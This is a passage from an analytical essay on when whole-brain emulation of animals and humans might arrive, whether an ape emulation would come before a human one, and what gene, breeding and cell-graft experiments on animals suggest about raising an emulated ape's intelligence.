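*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) provides a more independent check, a survey of 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The worm date is a decade or more after Schons expects the fly. Only 7–12% of those invited replied, so the respondents may not be typical of the profession. Few neuroscientists have also had reason to think hard about a date in the next century.

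Neither forecast includes an ape, but its brain volume suggests roughly where it would fall. An ape's brain has about 800 times the volume of a mouse's, and a human's has about 2,400 times, so on a logarithmic scale the ape is about 86% of the way from mouse to human. If Schons's gap between mouse and human is about 13 years, the ape would come a little under two years before the human. With the survey's gap of 60 years, it would come eight or nine years before. This estimate is crude and assumes that somebody wants to emulate an ape at all. It makes it quite plausible that a human would be emulated decades after a mouse, but a delay of decades after an ape would need some cause other than brain size.

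### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, listed what a human emulation requires, gave each requirement a range of possible values and ran 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario draws a level of biological detail, usually near the electrical behaviour of individual neurons. This fixes the computing power required, C. The scenario also draws a hardware budget B, between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fitted these curves to past prices and let them level off. The hardware is ready in the first year when

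M(t) × B ≥ C

Serious work on scanning begins at a random date within 30 years of the paper. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought it the hardest part to predict. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

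Among the runs of Sandberg's model that succeed, half do so before 2064, and the middle half do so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computers never become powerful enough. Sandberg tells readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since the inputs are largely his own guesses.

The model doesn't include animals, but the gap between emulating animals and emulating humans depends heavily on which of the three ingredients comes last. If hardware comes last, as it did in 56% of the runs, people will see working emulations of small animals for years while the human brain remains too large to run. If neuroscience comes last, as it did in 35%, a breakthrough could be sudden. But when Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of runs and neuroscience in 51%.

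Twelve years later, the second set of shares looks more accurate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. The model's billion-dollar ceiling on computing also looks low now that companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. But the model sets no limit on the cost of scanning, which now looks like one of the largest expenses. More accurate inputs would therefore make hardware a less likely bottleneck but might not bring the date forward.

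Even if hardware is the last technology to be ready, it delays human emulation only a few years beyond ape emulation. Suppose the price of computing halves every 18 months and the computing power required grows in proportion to brain size. A project that could just afford to emulate an ape would have to wait about two and a half years to afford a human, unless it tripled its budget. The same calculation gives a wait of about five and a half years after a rhesus monkey and 15 years after a mouse.

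### What an insect emulation would reveal

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a successful insect emulation would put people in a good position to judge how far off a human one is, and that a mouse emulation would let them estimate the remaining distance "with a high degree of precision". At present nobody knows which biological details a model needs or whether a scan can supply them. A working insect emulation would resolve much of that uncertainty, and the remaining problem would mostly be size, whose cost engineers can estimate. Bostrom's sequence runs from the roundworm to the honeybee, the mouse, the rhesus monkey and the human, and includes no nonhuman apes. He describes the gaps after the first step as mostly quantitative.

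The step from insect to mouse is probably less a matter of scale than he suggests. Since nobody can record the activity of a whole mouse brain, modellers would have to infer much of what its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, an approach that Schons calls speculative. They would also have to model learning, which matters more in mammals and which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* identifies as the hardest part. A fly emulation would provide little evidence about whether either problem can be solved, but a mouse emulation that learned as mice do would show that both had mostly been solved. The step from mouse to ape or human would then be largely a matter of scale.

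Emulations of different species might also arrive almost together. Bostrom considers a case in which scans and fast computers are plentiful but the neuron models don't work. The simulated brain behaves as if it were having a seizure until somebody corrects the last error, and then it wakes up. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his book *Superintelligence*, highlights his point that the order in which the technologies mature determines how much warning people get. If modelling comes last, a laboratory could go from a working mouse emulation to a working human one about as fast as it could load the next scan, and apes would not be emulated any earlier than humans. Since data for the models now looks like the main obstacle, this case deserves more weight than it got in 2014.

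### Scanning, and the animals used to test it

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the scanning work in microscope-years, the work one microscope does running continuously for a year. A mouse brain needs about 80 microscope-years with current electron microscopes, or 20 machines for four years. The essay describes this scan as already done, but no laboratory has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at electron-microscope resolution. The estimate is close to the Wellcome Trust's figure of 20 microscopes for about five years. A human brain would need roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion.

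Swelling brain tissue before imaging it could make scanning a human brain much cheaper. With the light microscopes laboratories now use for this, the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes exist, but nobody has combined them with tissue swollen enough to trace every neuron. The essay estimates that doing so would reduce the scan to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to around $4 billion. Finishing in one year would then require 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Many of these estimates were made with the AI model Claude.

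By the same method, scanning an ape's brain would take about a third as much work as scanning a human's, or some 5,000 microscope-years. Anyone who built a facility to scan an ape's brain in one year could scan a human's in three with the same machines and staff. A mouse's brain would take only about seven microscope-years, so a mouse project could succeed without anyone owning the equipment needed for a primate.

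The essay expects teams to test on animals before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain. If a team discovers afterwards that it missed an important molecule, or that swelling distorted part of the tissue, it can't scan that brain again. The essay recommends scanning at least one complete mouse brain first, and probably several, to check that the scans hold enough information and that the resulting models work. A cautious team might then go on to intermediate species such as monkeys.

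This supports the first half of Templeton's premise, since animals would come before humans for engineering reasons even if no law required it. It gives little support to the second half. A test animal is useful only if the team can compare the copy with the original, and a team can train a mouse, record from its brain, kill it and scan it within a few months. Even *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and reviving people, suggests worms or flies for the first prototypes.

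### Would anyone use an ape?

American laboratories still kept chimpanzees for medical research when Templeton wrote in 2001. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, announced that it would stop supporting such research and retire the chimpanzees it still held. The same year, the Fish and Wildlife Service extended endangered status to captive chimpanzees. Invasive work on them now requires a permit, which the agency said it would grant only for work that benefits the species. In the European Union, Directive 2010/63 forbids experiments on great apes, with a narrow exception for saving the species or responding to an outbreak of dangerous disease in people. An emulation project could look for a country with weaker rules, but it would lose most public funding and many potential collaborators.

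Monkeys are much easier to use in experiments than apes. The European directive allows experiments on them for basic research and for serious human diseases if no other species is suitable, and American laboratories use tens of thousands a year. Neuroscientists already record from macaques and marmosets, and know far more about their individual neurons than about any ape's. Zanichelli and colleagues mention both monkeys among the species their report had no room to cover, but mention no apes. If a primate is emulated between mouse and human, it is much more likely to be a macaque or a marmoset than an ape.

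Other technologies followed this pattern. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and macaques by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned an ape or a person. Chinese researchers produced gene-edited monkeys in 2014, and in 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, in breach of the rules and without an intermediate step in apes. The gap between monkeys and humans lasted less than five years in gene editing but has continued in cloning.

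The one legal way to emulate an ape is to scan the brain of one that died of natural causes in a zoo or sanctuary, which restrictions on experiments don't prevent. American researchers already maintain a collection of chimpanzee brains for study. But the team would have no recordings of the animal's neurons, so it would have to infer their behaviour from the dead tissue, using rules learned in mice and monkeys. If those rules are good enough to emulate a dead ape's brain, they are probably close to good enough for a dead person's.

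### The donor's brain

People who want to be uploaded have similarly argued that animals need not come first. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that running an upload is legally just processing a scan of a dead body, so it requires neither a drug regulator's approval nor prior animal trials. The commenter added that animal trials would be of limited help because a human brain is much larger and may fail in ways that don't show up in animals, and that a person, unlike a cat, can consent to experiments on a copy of themselves.

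The commenter has a strong case on scanning. US federal rules on human-subject research define a subject as a living individual, so they mostly don't apply to scans of donated brains. Connectomics groups have also begun work on human tissue without waiting for apes. They have already imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in the same detail as mouse cortex, although people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

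Few governments have considered the question of running the copy, and a court might well treat a working copy that recognised its family as more than a processed scan. Others in the discussion replied that if conscious programs matter morally, an upload that half works could be worse than one that fails completely. They expected animal research to solve some of the basic problems first. Their argument is close to Templeton's own reason for expecting a ban on human copies.

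So the objection moves the gap to a later stage, between having a human scan and having legal permission to run and alter the copy. Little would stop a laboratory from scanning a human soon after it can scan an ape, or before. The legal gap could last for decades if legislatures treated uploads as they treat human cloning, or close to no time if a dying volunteer consented in a country with no law on the subject. A legislature that worried about suffering in software might also protect copied apes, which would end the period when laboratories could experiment freely on emulated apes but not on emulated humans.

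### AI before human emulation

These forecasts leave out the most likely competitor, ordinary AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts AGI five to ten years away, and progress during 2026 makes the early end of that range look more plausible than the late end. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and the essay adds that even this would probably be a generic human brain with fixed synapses.

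AGI would speed up emulation, but the essay argues that emulation still could not be immediate, because several steps take a fixed amount of time and have to happen in order. To learn how synapses change, researchers would probably grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure the results, and the neurons take one to three months to mature. Researchers need those results before a test on mice can be informative, and that test has to succeed before anyone risks a human brain. Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue takes several more weeks, however many machines are available. The essay estimates a total of about six months if everything works first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year more realistic. Schons agrees that chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be processed, and is sceptical that AI would shorten the whole process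 dramatically.

The year is a minimum and depends on guesses about steps nobody has attempted. The essay also allows that a very capable AI might be able to simulate the molecular machinery of synapses and skip most of the experiments. The order is more certain than the length of the gap. Human emulation would come first only if AI stalled for decades or emulation attracted money on the scale that AI does.

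The likely sequence is then a fly or a fish, AGI, a mouse, perhaps a monkey, and a human. The mouse could come before AGI if Schons is right about the 2030s and AI progress is slow. In the likely sequence, getting from mouse to human might take only months, with AI systems already doing the research, so there would be no period of years in which an emulated ape was the most promising mind to improve. Neuroscience could also advance AI even if no emulation is finished. Bostrom thinks a push towards emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI.

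An ape emulation could still matter if governments stopped further AI development and kept it stopped. The essay gives about a 1% chance to a world that coordinates on such a moratorium and in which emulations are also useful for safety. It assumes the moratorium has the same risk of collapse every month, so the chance that it lasts for a time T is e^(−T/L), where L is its average length. McCluskey estimated that raising a bonobo to human level would take one to ten years. If L is ten years and the first ape emulation takes one year, the chance that the moratorium outlasts the work is about 82% at the short end of his range and 33% at the long end. The ban on human emulations would have to last just as long.

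## What experiments on living animals show about raising intelligence

If a moratorium on AI holds and a laboratory has an ape emulation, McCluskey's estimate of one to ten years depends on whether modest changes can make an ape's mind as able as a person's. Nobody can test this on an emulation yet, but psychologists have measured many of the differences between apes and people, and biologists have spent a century trying to make rats, mice, fish and monkeys more intelligent.

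### What apes can already do

The best evidence for a small gap is still Kanzi, the bonobo McCluskey cites. Kanzi, who died in 2025, heard English from infancy and understood far more than he could express. He answered by pointing at a board that *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki* describes as having 395 symbols, each standing for an English word.

Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, revisits a 1993 study in which Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave Kanzi 660 spoken commands. Many were too odd for him to have heard before, such as to put pine needles in the refrigerator. For 416 of the 660 commands, the speaker was behind a one-way mirror and could not give the answer away by gesture. Kanzi carried out about 72% of the commands correctly, and a two-year-old girl who took a similar test managed about 66%.

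A listener who knows the words but not the grammar can often guess what a command means, so the useful evidence comes from 20 pairs of commands that reverse the roles of the same objects, such as "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke". The original team marked Kanzi's responses to 31 of these 40 commands as correct and 7 as partly correct. Schoenemann marked only whether Kanzi understood the grammar, and by that standard Kanzi got both commands right in 14 of the 20 pairs. An ape who knew the words but guessed the order would get about 5 pairs right on average, and would reach 14 about once in 30,000 attempts.

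The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that the team marked Kanzi too generously. When told to pour the juice in the egg, Kanzi sniffed the bowl, shook it, and complied only after the experimenter had repeated the request several times, but the team counted this as correct. However, a stricter marker would have to reject many pairs to remove the effect. With 10 pairs right instead of 14, luck would still produce such a score only about one time in 70.

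But Kanzi's grammar had a clear limit. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes Robert Truswell's reanalysis of requests that name two objects, such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato". Truswell reasoned that a listener who can't combine two nouns into one unit would bring only the oil a third of the time, only the tomato a third of the time, and both by luck a third of the time. Kanzi succeeded in 4 of the 18 usable cases, far below his usual score. People build complicated ideas by combining phrases into larger ones, so this is a serious gap in a mind meant to eventually do research.

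Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared many more animals, giving 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten were about space, quantities and causes, and six were about other individuals.

| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
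| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Species explained about 14% of the variation in scores on the physical tests and 72% on the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes. They think children are born with special skills for learning from others, which give them access to what people in their society already know. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

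The comparison favors the apes in one respect, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. But it may underrate the apes in another, because people designed and ran the tests. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing* argues that methods strongly affect such results, and lists apes that followed human pointing or spoken requests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when another ape replaced the human experimenter.

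Apes also plan ahead, at least for a few hours. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (Mulcahy and Call, 2006), five bonobos and five orangutans learned to get food out of a device with a tool. They then had to choose the right tool, carry it to another room and bring it back an hour later, and they did so more often than expected by chance. One bonobo and one orangutan also managed it overnight. But *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) found that five ravens did at least as well on similar tasks, with delays of up to 17 hours.

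Either planning of this kind needs much less brain than an ape has, or the tasks don't require planning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) supports the second explanation. Lind simulated a learner that cannot think about the future but comes to value objects that have led to food, and it reproduced the main results for both apes and ravens. In any case, saving a tool until morning is very different from carrying out a research project that succeeds only after months of failed attempts.

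### More neurons, or a different kind of mind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it. Most of the figures below come from this method, but the chimpanzee total is estimated from the size of its brain.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
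|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 14 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | About 7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

Herculano-Houzel infers from these numbers that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Among primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size, and humans have about as many as expected for a primate with a brain that large. If scale alone explains human intelligence, experimenters could bring a chimpanzee to human level by roughly doubling its cortex and tripling the rest of its brain, which would suit Templeton's plan well.

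Neuron counts predict ability poorly across distant species. The neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has about 37 billion neurons in long-finned pilot whales, more than twice as many as in humans. Ravens have just over a billion in the comparable part of their brains, fewer than macaques have, yet they match apes on some tests. How the neurons connect and what the animal learns must matter a great deal.

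The rival view is that humans differ from apes in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans reason about abstract relations, for example by seeing that two pairs are alike because each contains matching objects. Others point to language or to cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. Herrmann and colleagues' results fit the cultural version best. The two-year-old children they tested did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, even though a child's brain at that age is already about two and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's.

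The two readings could both be partly right. Language might need only a larger primate brain with a few changes in wiring, and once people could talk, culture would produce the rest of the difference between humans and other apes. Testing this would require enlarging an ape's cortex and raising the animal among people, which is roughly Templeton's experiment. If culture accounts for most of the difference, more neurons would give an ape emulation the capacity to learn but little reason to copy what people show it, so its owners would also have to change how it attends to others.

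McCluskey's evidence on size is the correlation between brain size and IQ, which is weaker evidence than it looks either way. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 in a meta-analysis of 88 studies, and Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in brain scans of more than 13,000 people in Britain. Brain volume therefore accounts for only about 4–6% of the variation in test scores.

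Brain volume varies among adults with a standard deviation of roughly 10%, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the correlation between them is 0.24, a brain 10% larger than average is associated with an IQ about 3.6 points higher. Extrapolating to a brain a third of human size predicts that an ape would have an IQ of about 76. People with an IQ of 76 hold conversations and usually read, so this prediction is far too high. The correlation among healthy people evidently can't show how much an ape's smaller brain limits its intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, apparently made stone tools, which suggests that the limit is not strict.

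### Mice with better memories

Biologists have improved memory in animals many times by changing a single gene. In the most famous case, the "Doogie" mouse of 1999, Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, and young animals have more of them than adults.

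Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, reports that the Doogie mice found a hidden platform in a water maze better than their normal littermates, and learned and unlearned fears faster. Leff (1999) reported that the Doogie mice remembered objects four to five times as long. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, used the method in rats, which also remembered better. This is about as strong as the evidence for a single small change gets, because the effect is large, its mechanism is reasonably clear and it appears in two species.

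But the change had a drawback. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that the mice reacted more strongly to inflammation than normal mice did, although they responded normally to brief pain.

Lee lists 47 types of mutant mouse with enhanced memory. The list is less encouraging for anyone who wants to improve an emulation than its length suggests. In 46 of the 47, researchers found the improvement in the water maze or in fear conditioning, in which a mouse learns to associate a place or a sound with a shock. Two types that did better in the maze did worse at learning to fear a place. Almost every type has a change to a single gene, so the list doesn't show whether the effects of ten such changes would add up or cancel out. Lee also notes that most changes to genes active in the brain make memory worse.

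In 26 of the 47, the researchers improved memory by deleting a gene. Evolution could have deleted the same genes at any time, so those genes presumably do something useful for a wild mouse that laboratory tests don't measure. Perhaps they help it forget what no longer matters, or keep its brain from becoming overexcited. An emulation's owners might not care about some of these functions, but they would first have to find out what the functions are.

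### Human genes in animal brains

Templeton wanted to alter an ape in the ways that humans differ from it. Geneticists have begun a version of this by putting human genes into animals. It is hard to know which genes to choose, because human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Wu (2019), in *After many a summer dies the swan*, points out that a list of these differences can't show what each one does, and that the only way to find out is to replace the genes.

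The most promising candidate so far is ARHGAP11B, a human-only gene that makes the developing brain produce more stem cells. Wieland Huttner's group at MPI-CBG, a Max Planck institute for cell biology in Dresden, put it into mice, which kept a larger neocortex into adulthood. MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* (2021) reports that the team and its Czech colleagues gave the adult mice four tests of learning and memory. In one, the mice could drink in only one corner of the cage, and the corner changed daily in a pattern. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes. They were also less anxious and spent more time in the brightly lit middle of an open arena.

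The paper on these mice, *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice* (Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues, 2021), claims less than the institute's headline. It describes the results as consistent with the larger neocortex underlying some of the changes in behaviour. A calmer mouse might also make fewer mistakes when its water moves, even if it is no smarter.

The same gene has a clearer effect on the anatomy of monkeys. MPI-CBG's *Evolutionary key for a bigger brain* describes marmoset fetuses in which the gene produced a larger neocortex, with folds that marmosets normally lack. The researchers examined the fetuses about 50 days before birth and, for ethical reasons, did not let any develop further, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

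An ape's brain might respond more strongly to ARHGAP11B than a mouse's. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator in human* reports that ARHGAP11B increases the number of these stem cells more when it acts together with GLUD2, which apes and humans have and mice lack. This is evidence for Templeton's claim that an ape already has most of the parts, but it concerns how many cells a brain grows, not what the brain can do.

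Duke University researchers have had similar results with HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene for brain growth. *Bigger Brains* (Rood, 2015) reported that mice with the human version had brains 12% larger than mice with the chimpanzee version. The geneticist Eddy Rubin told National Geographic that the difference could be due to the mice having different numbers of copies. Liu, Mosti and colleagues addressed this in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025) by editing the mouse's own copy, and still found a significantly larger neocortex with more neurons. The Duke team was planning tests of behaviour in 2015, but ten years later ZME Science reported that it was still unclear whether the larger brains made the mice smarter.

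*Unraveling Neurodevelopment* reports that mice with the human gene SERPINA3 grew more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and learned and remembered better. In *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) deleted a stretch of DNA that changed unusually fast during human evolution, and the mice became less flexible in their thinking. The deletion shows that this DNA matters for flexible thinking, but it is weaker evidence about raising intelligence, because impairing a brain is much easier than improving one.

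The closest anyone has come to creating an enhanced ape is a group of macaques. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) inserted between two and nine copies of a human gene for brain development into monkey embryos. They produced eight monkeys, five of which survived, and later three fetuses, which they killed to study their brains. The surviving monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, but did not end up larger. The grey matter of the cortex reached its peak volume 164 days late on average.

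The monkeys then took a memory test in which they had to recognise a coloured shape after a delay of up to 32 seconds. They scored better than ordinary monkeys at every delay and responded faster. The result is statistically significant, but with at most five enhanced monkeys, one or two bright individuals could have produced much of the difference. All five enhanced monkeys had also been born by caesarean section and raised by people, whereas half of the ordinary monkeys in the wider study had been raised by their mothers. Shi and colleagues call their cognitive results preliminary.

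Another approach is to add human cells instead of human genes. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester grafted human glial progenitors into the brains of newborn mice. These cells grow into glia, which support neurons and influence their synapses. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that the human cells spread widely, touched more synapses than mouse glia do and transmitted calcium signals faster. The mice learned better and their synapses strengthened more easily. Mice that received mouse cells did not improve, so the surgery was not the cause.

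A later experiment makes this harder to interpret. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, old mice had better spatial memory if their human glia carried a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. That mutation is not an enhancement in people, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting such grafts.

Several of these changes altered the animals' feelings as well as their memory. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an opinion preprint, argues from three types of mouse that how much a mind suffers depends on how its intelligence was raised, not on how intelligent it is. Three types are far too few to establish such a rule. But the Doogie mice's pain and the ARHGAP11B mice's calm suggest that owners who tried to improve an ape emulation's memory would often change its emotions by accident.

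### Breeding for ability

Templeton and McCluskey both rely on trying many variants and keeping the best, so selective breeding is a closer analogy to their plans than changing any single gene. Robert Tryon began the classic experiment at Berkeley in the 1920s with 142 rats and a maze that had 17 choice points. He bred one line from the rats that made the fewest errors and another from those that made the most. By the seventh generation, the two lines' error scores barely overlapped. Further selection widened the gap very little.

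Lloyd Searle (1949) tested Tryon's "bright" and "dull" lines of rats on some thirty measures of behaviour, including other mazes, and found that the "bright" rats were not better overall. They were more strongly motivated by food, and the "dull" rats were more afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon had selected for whatever helped a rat through one maze, and much of that was temperament.

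Upbringing can also hide the effects of breeding. Cooper and Zubek (1958) raised bright and dull rats from a different breeding experiment in either bare or stimulating cages. Both lines made about 170 errors in a maze when raised in bare cages. In stimulating cages, the bright rats made about 111 errors and the dull rats about 120, compared with 117 and 164 for rats raised normally. Stimulation therefore helped the dull rats about as much as generations of breeding had helped the bright ones.

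Guppies are a better test of whether brain size itself helps. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred lines of fish for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After only two generations, the brains differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better at telling two symbols from four, but large-brained males did not. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts (20% smaller in males, 8% in females) and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood.

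A breeder would do better to select on many tasks at once. Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that mice that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single common factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Mice therefore seem to have something like a general learning ability, which breeders could in principle select for. But there is no evidence that such selection can take a species past the limits of its kind of mind, just as selecting the brightest children in every generation would not show what a superhuman mind is like.

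### What would be different in software

Some of the obstacles in these experiments would not apply to an emulation, because it has no gut to shrink and its cortex doesn't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal. Drawbacks that arise inside the brain, such as the Doogie mice's greater sensitivity to inflammation, could well remain.

Copying would also let experimenters detect improvements too small to find in any monkey experiment. Shi and colleagues had to compare a handful of enhanced monkeys with others that had different genes and upbringings. The owners of an ape emulation could make two thousand copies of it, alter half and give them all the same tests. They could also reset any copy that the change had damaged.

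Selection would work faster too. Breeders predict the gain from one generation with a simple equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit through their genes, and R is how far the offspring exceed the old average. In most animals h² for learning ability is well below 1, because offspring don't inherit the effects of their parents' training and luck. A copied emulation keeps everything, including what it has learned, so in effect h² is 1. But identical copies of a single ape have no differences to select among, so experimenters would have to create the variation themselves. If the results resembled those in Lee's mice, most of their changes would do harm.

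Many of the changes that work in animals would have no direct equivalent in an emulation. ARHGAP11B, MCPH1 and HARE5 all act while the brain is growing. An adult ape's brain is no longer growing, so anyone emulating it would have to add new neurons and work out how to connect them, or simulate development from an embryo, which is much harder than emulation. A change like the one in the Doogie mice would be easier to copy because it affects how existing synapses adjust during learning, but it would still need realistic plasticity, which current whole-brain models lack.

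An enlarged ape would also need an upbringing, which conflicts with Templeton's hope of running a thousand trials in a day. At 730 times normal speed, a minute's pause by a human teacher would last twelve hours for the ape, so human parents could raise it only at about normal speed, which would take years. Without human parents, it would have to learn from recordings, software or other apes, but chimpanzees learned very little by watching in Herrmann and colleagues' test.

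The main reason for doubt is the size of the required change. Guppy breeding and HARE5 each changed brain size by about a tenth, whereas Templeton's experimenters would need to roughly triple the size of the ape's brain. No experiment has come close to that, so there is little evidence about whether it would produce a human-level mind. A laboratory could get much better evidence from an emulated mouse long before anyone scanned an ape. It could triple the mouse's cortex, let the animal learn for a simulated year, and test it on problems that were not used to choose the design.

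## Who or what would improve an emulation with animal motivations

An ape's motivations would be a serious obstacle only if the emulation were supposed to improve itself. It would mostly want food, safety and company, and a bigger cortex is not an obvious way to get them, so it would be unlikely to enlarge, teach and test itself. If an owner did this work for profit, the emulation would only need to try hard on its tests. Researchers might also use what they learned from a half-finished emulation to build a different machine, which need not have an ape's motivations.

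### Owners with their own reasons

An owner who bred emulations as McCluskey suggests would give the altered copies a task that apes do badly, such as finding patterns in financial data, and keep the copies that did best. The emulated apes would have to make an effort, which the owner can arrange with rewards, but they wouldn't have to understand the project or approve of it.

Rewards can get living rats to follow commands without knowing what the commands are for. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues (2002) fitted five rats with brain electrodes and backpacks holding remote-controlled stimulators. A pulse to the brain area that handles touch from the whiskers on one side was the signal to turn that way. A pulse to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that carries reward signals, drove the rat forward and rewarded it for obeying.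 Genome Biology (2002) reported that the operator could guide a rat through pipes and around mazes from 500 metres away. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* adds that the rats crossed piles of broken concrete and entered brightly lit open arenas, which rats instinctively avoid.

The owner of an emulation that can learn could do the same without surgery, because software can activate any simulated neuron directly.

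But the human operator did the navigating. The stimulation made the rats obedient and energetic, and even overcame their fear of open spaces, but it did not help them work out where to go. Similarly, an owner could get an ape emulation to spend all day on a mathematical problem, but the ape would still fail to solve the problem. Rewards let an owner ignore what the emulation wants, but the owner still has to find the changes that make it more capable.

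McCluskey guessed that armed forces might want a smarter bonobo, and the military has already paid for work on directing animal minds. Science News' *Rescue Rat* reports that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the rat work. With an earthquake in India and the attacks of September 2001 in mind, the researchers hoped that guided rats could eventually search collapsed buildings. But the project needed only what a rat can already do, under human control, and an owner who wants a tool may well prefer an obedient animal to a clever one.

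The commercial motives look weaker now than when McCluskey listed them. A bank or a game company can use ordinary AI, which starts far ahead of an ape at such work and doesn't need years of upbringing. But one determined owner would be enough to improve an emulation. *Uploaded Bonobos* considers rules limiting ownership to people with little reason to improve the animals, and notes that someone could still break into the computers and steal copies. If the makers published the software, as Templeton expects, anyone could get a copy without stealing it.

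Finding changes that work is the harder problem, because a faithful copy of a brain is about as hard to understand as the brain. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by human emulations, Hanson assumes that emulations stay hard to understand for a long time and that quick adjustments would at most double their IQ before the returns diminish. IQ ranks people against each other, so it's not clear what doubling it would mean. In his review of the book, *The Age of Em* (2016), McCluskey suggests emulated bonobos as a possible exception. He writes that if adjusting them produced superhuman minds, Hanson's assumptions about how adjustable such brains are would need only small changes.

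Apes may be a special case. Human ancestors had ape-sized brains a few million years ago, so we know that some series of changes leads from that kind of brain to a human one. Nobody has comparable proof that similar changes could continue past the human level. But evolution worked by changing how brains develop, so its success does not show which parts of an adult ape's brain an owner should edit.

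Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes two kinds of upload, one much easier to improve than the other. The first is an enormous list of numbered neurons with their properties and connections, and random changes mostly break it. The second looks like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with learning algorithms that a programmer can read and a huge table of numbers that holds one individual's memories and habits. An owner of the second kind could train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in the cortex. The owner could also replace the innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price, and the emulation would then no longer have the animal's motivations.

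Byrnes, who works on AI safety, would prefer an opaque emulation, since nobody could do much with it except run it, but he doubts that anyone can make one. He gives examples of brain cells whose behaviour researchers could reproduce only after long study of what the cells were for. During suckling, for instance, a group of neurons releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes. The neurons fire together although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. Physiologists took about twenty years to explain how, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. If Byrnes is right, whoever finishes an ape emulation will already understand a good deal about how to alter it.

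### Searching over copies

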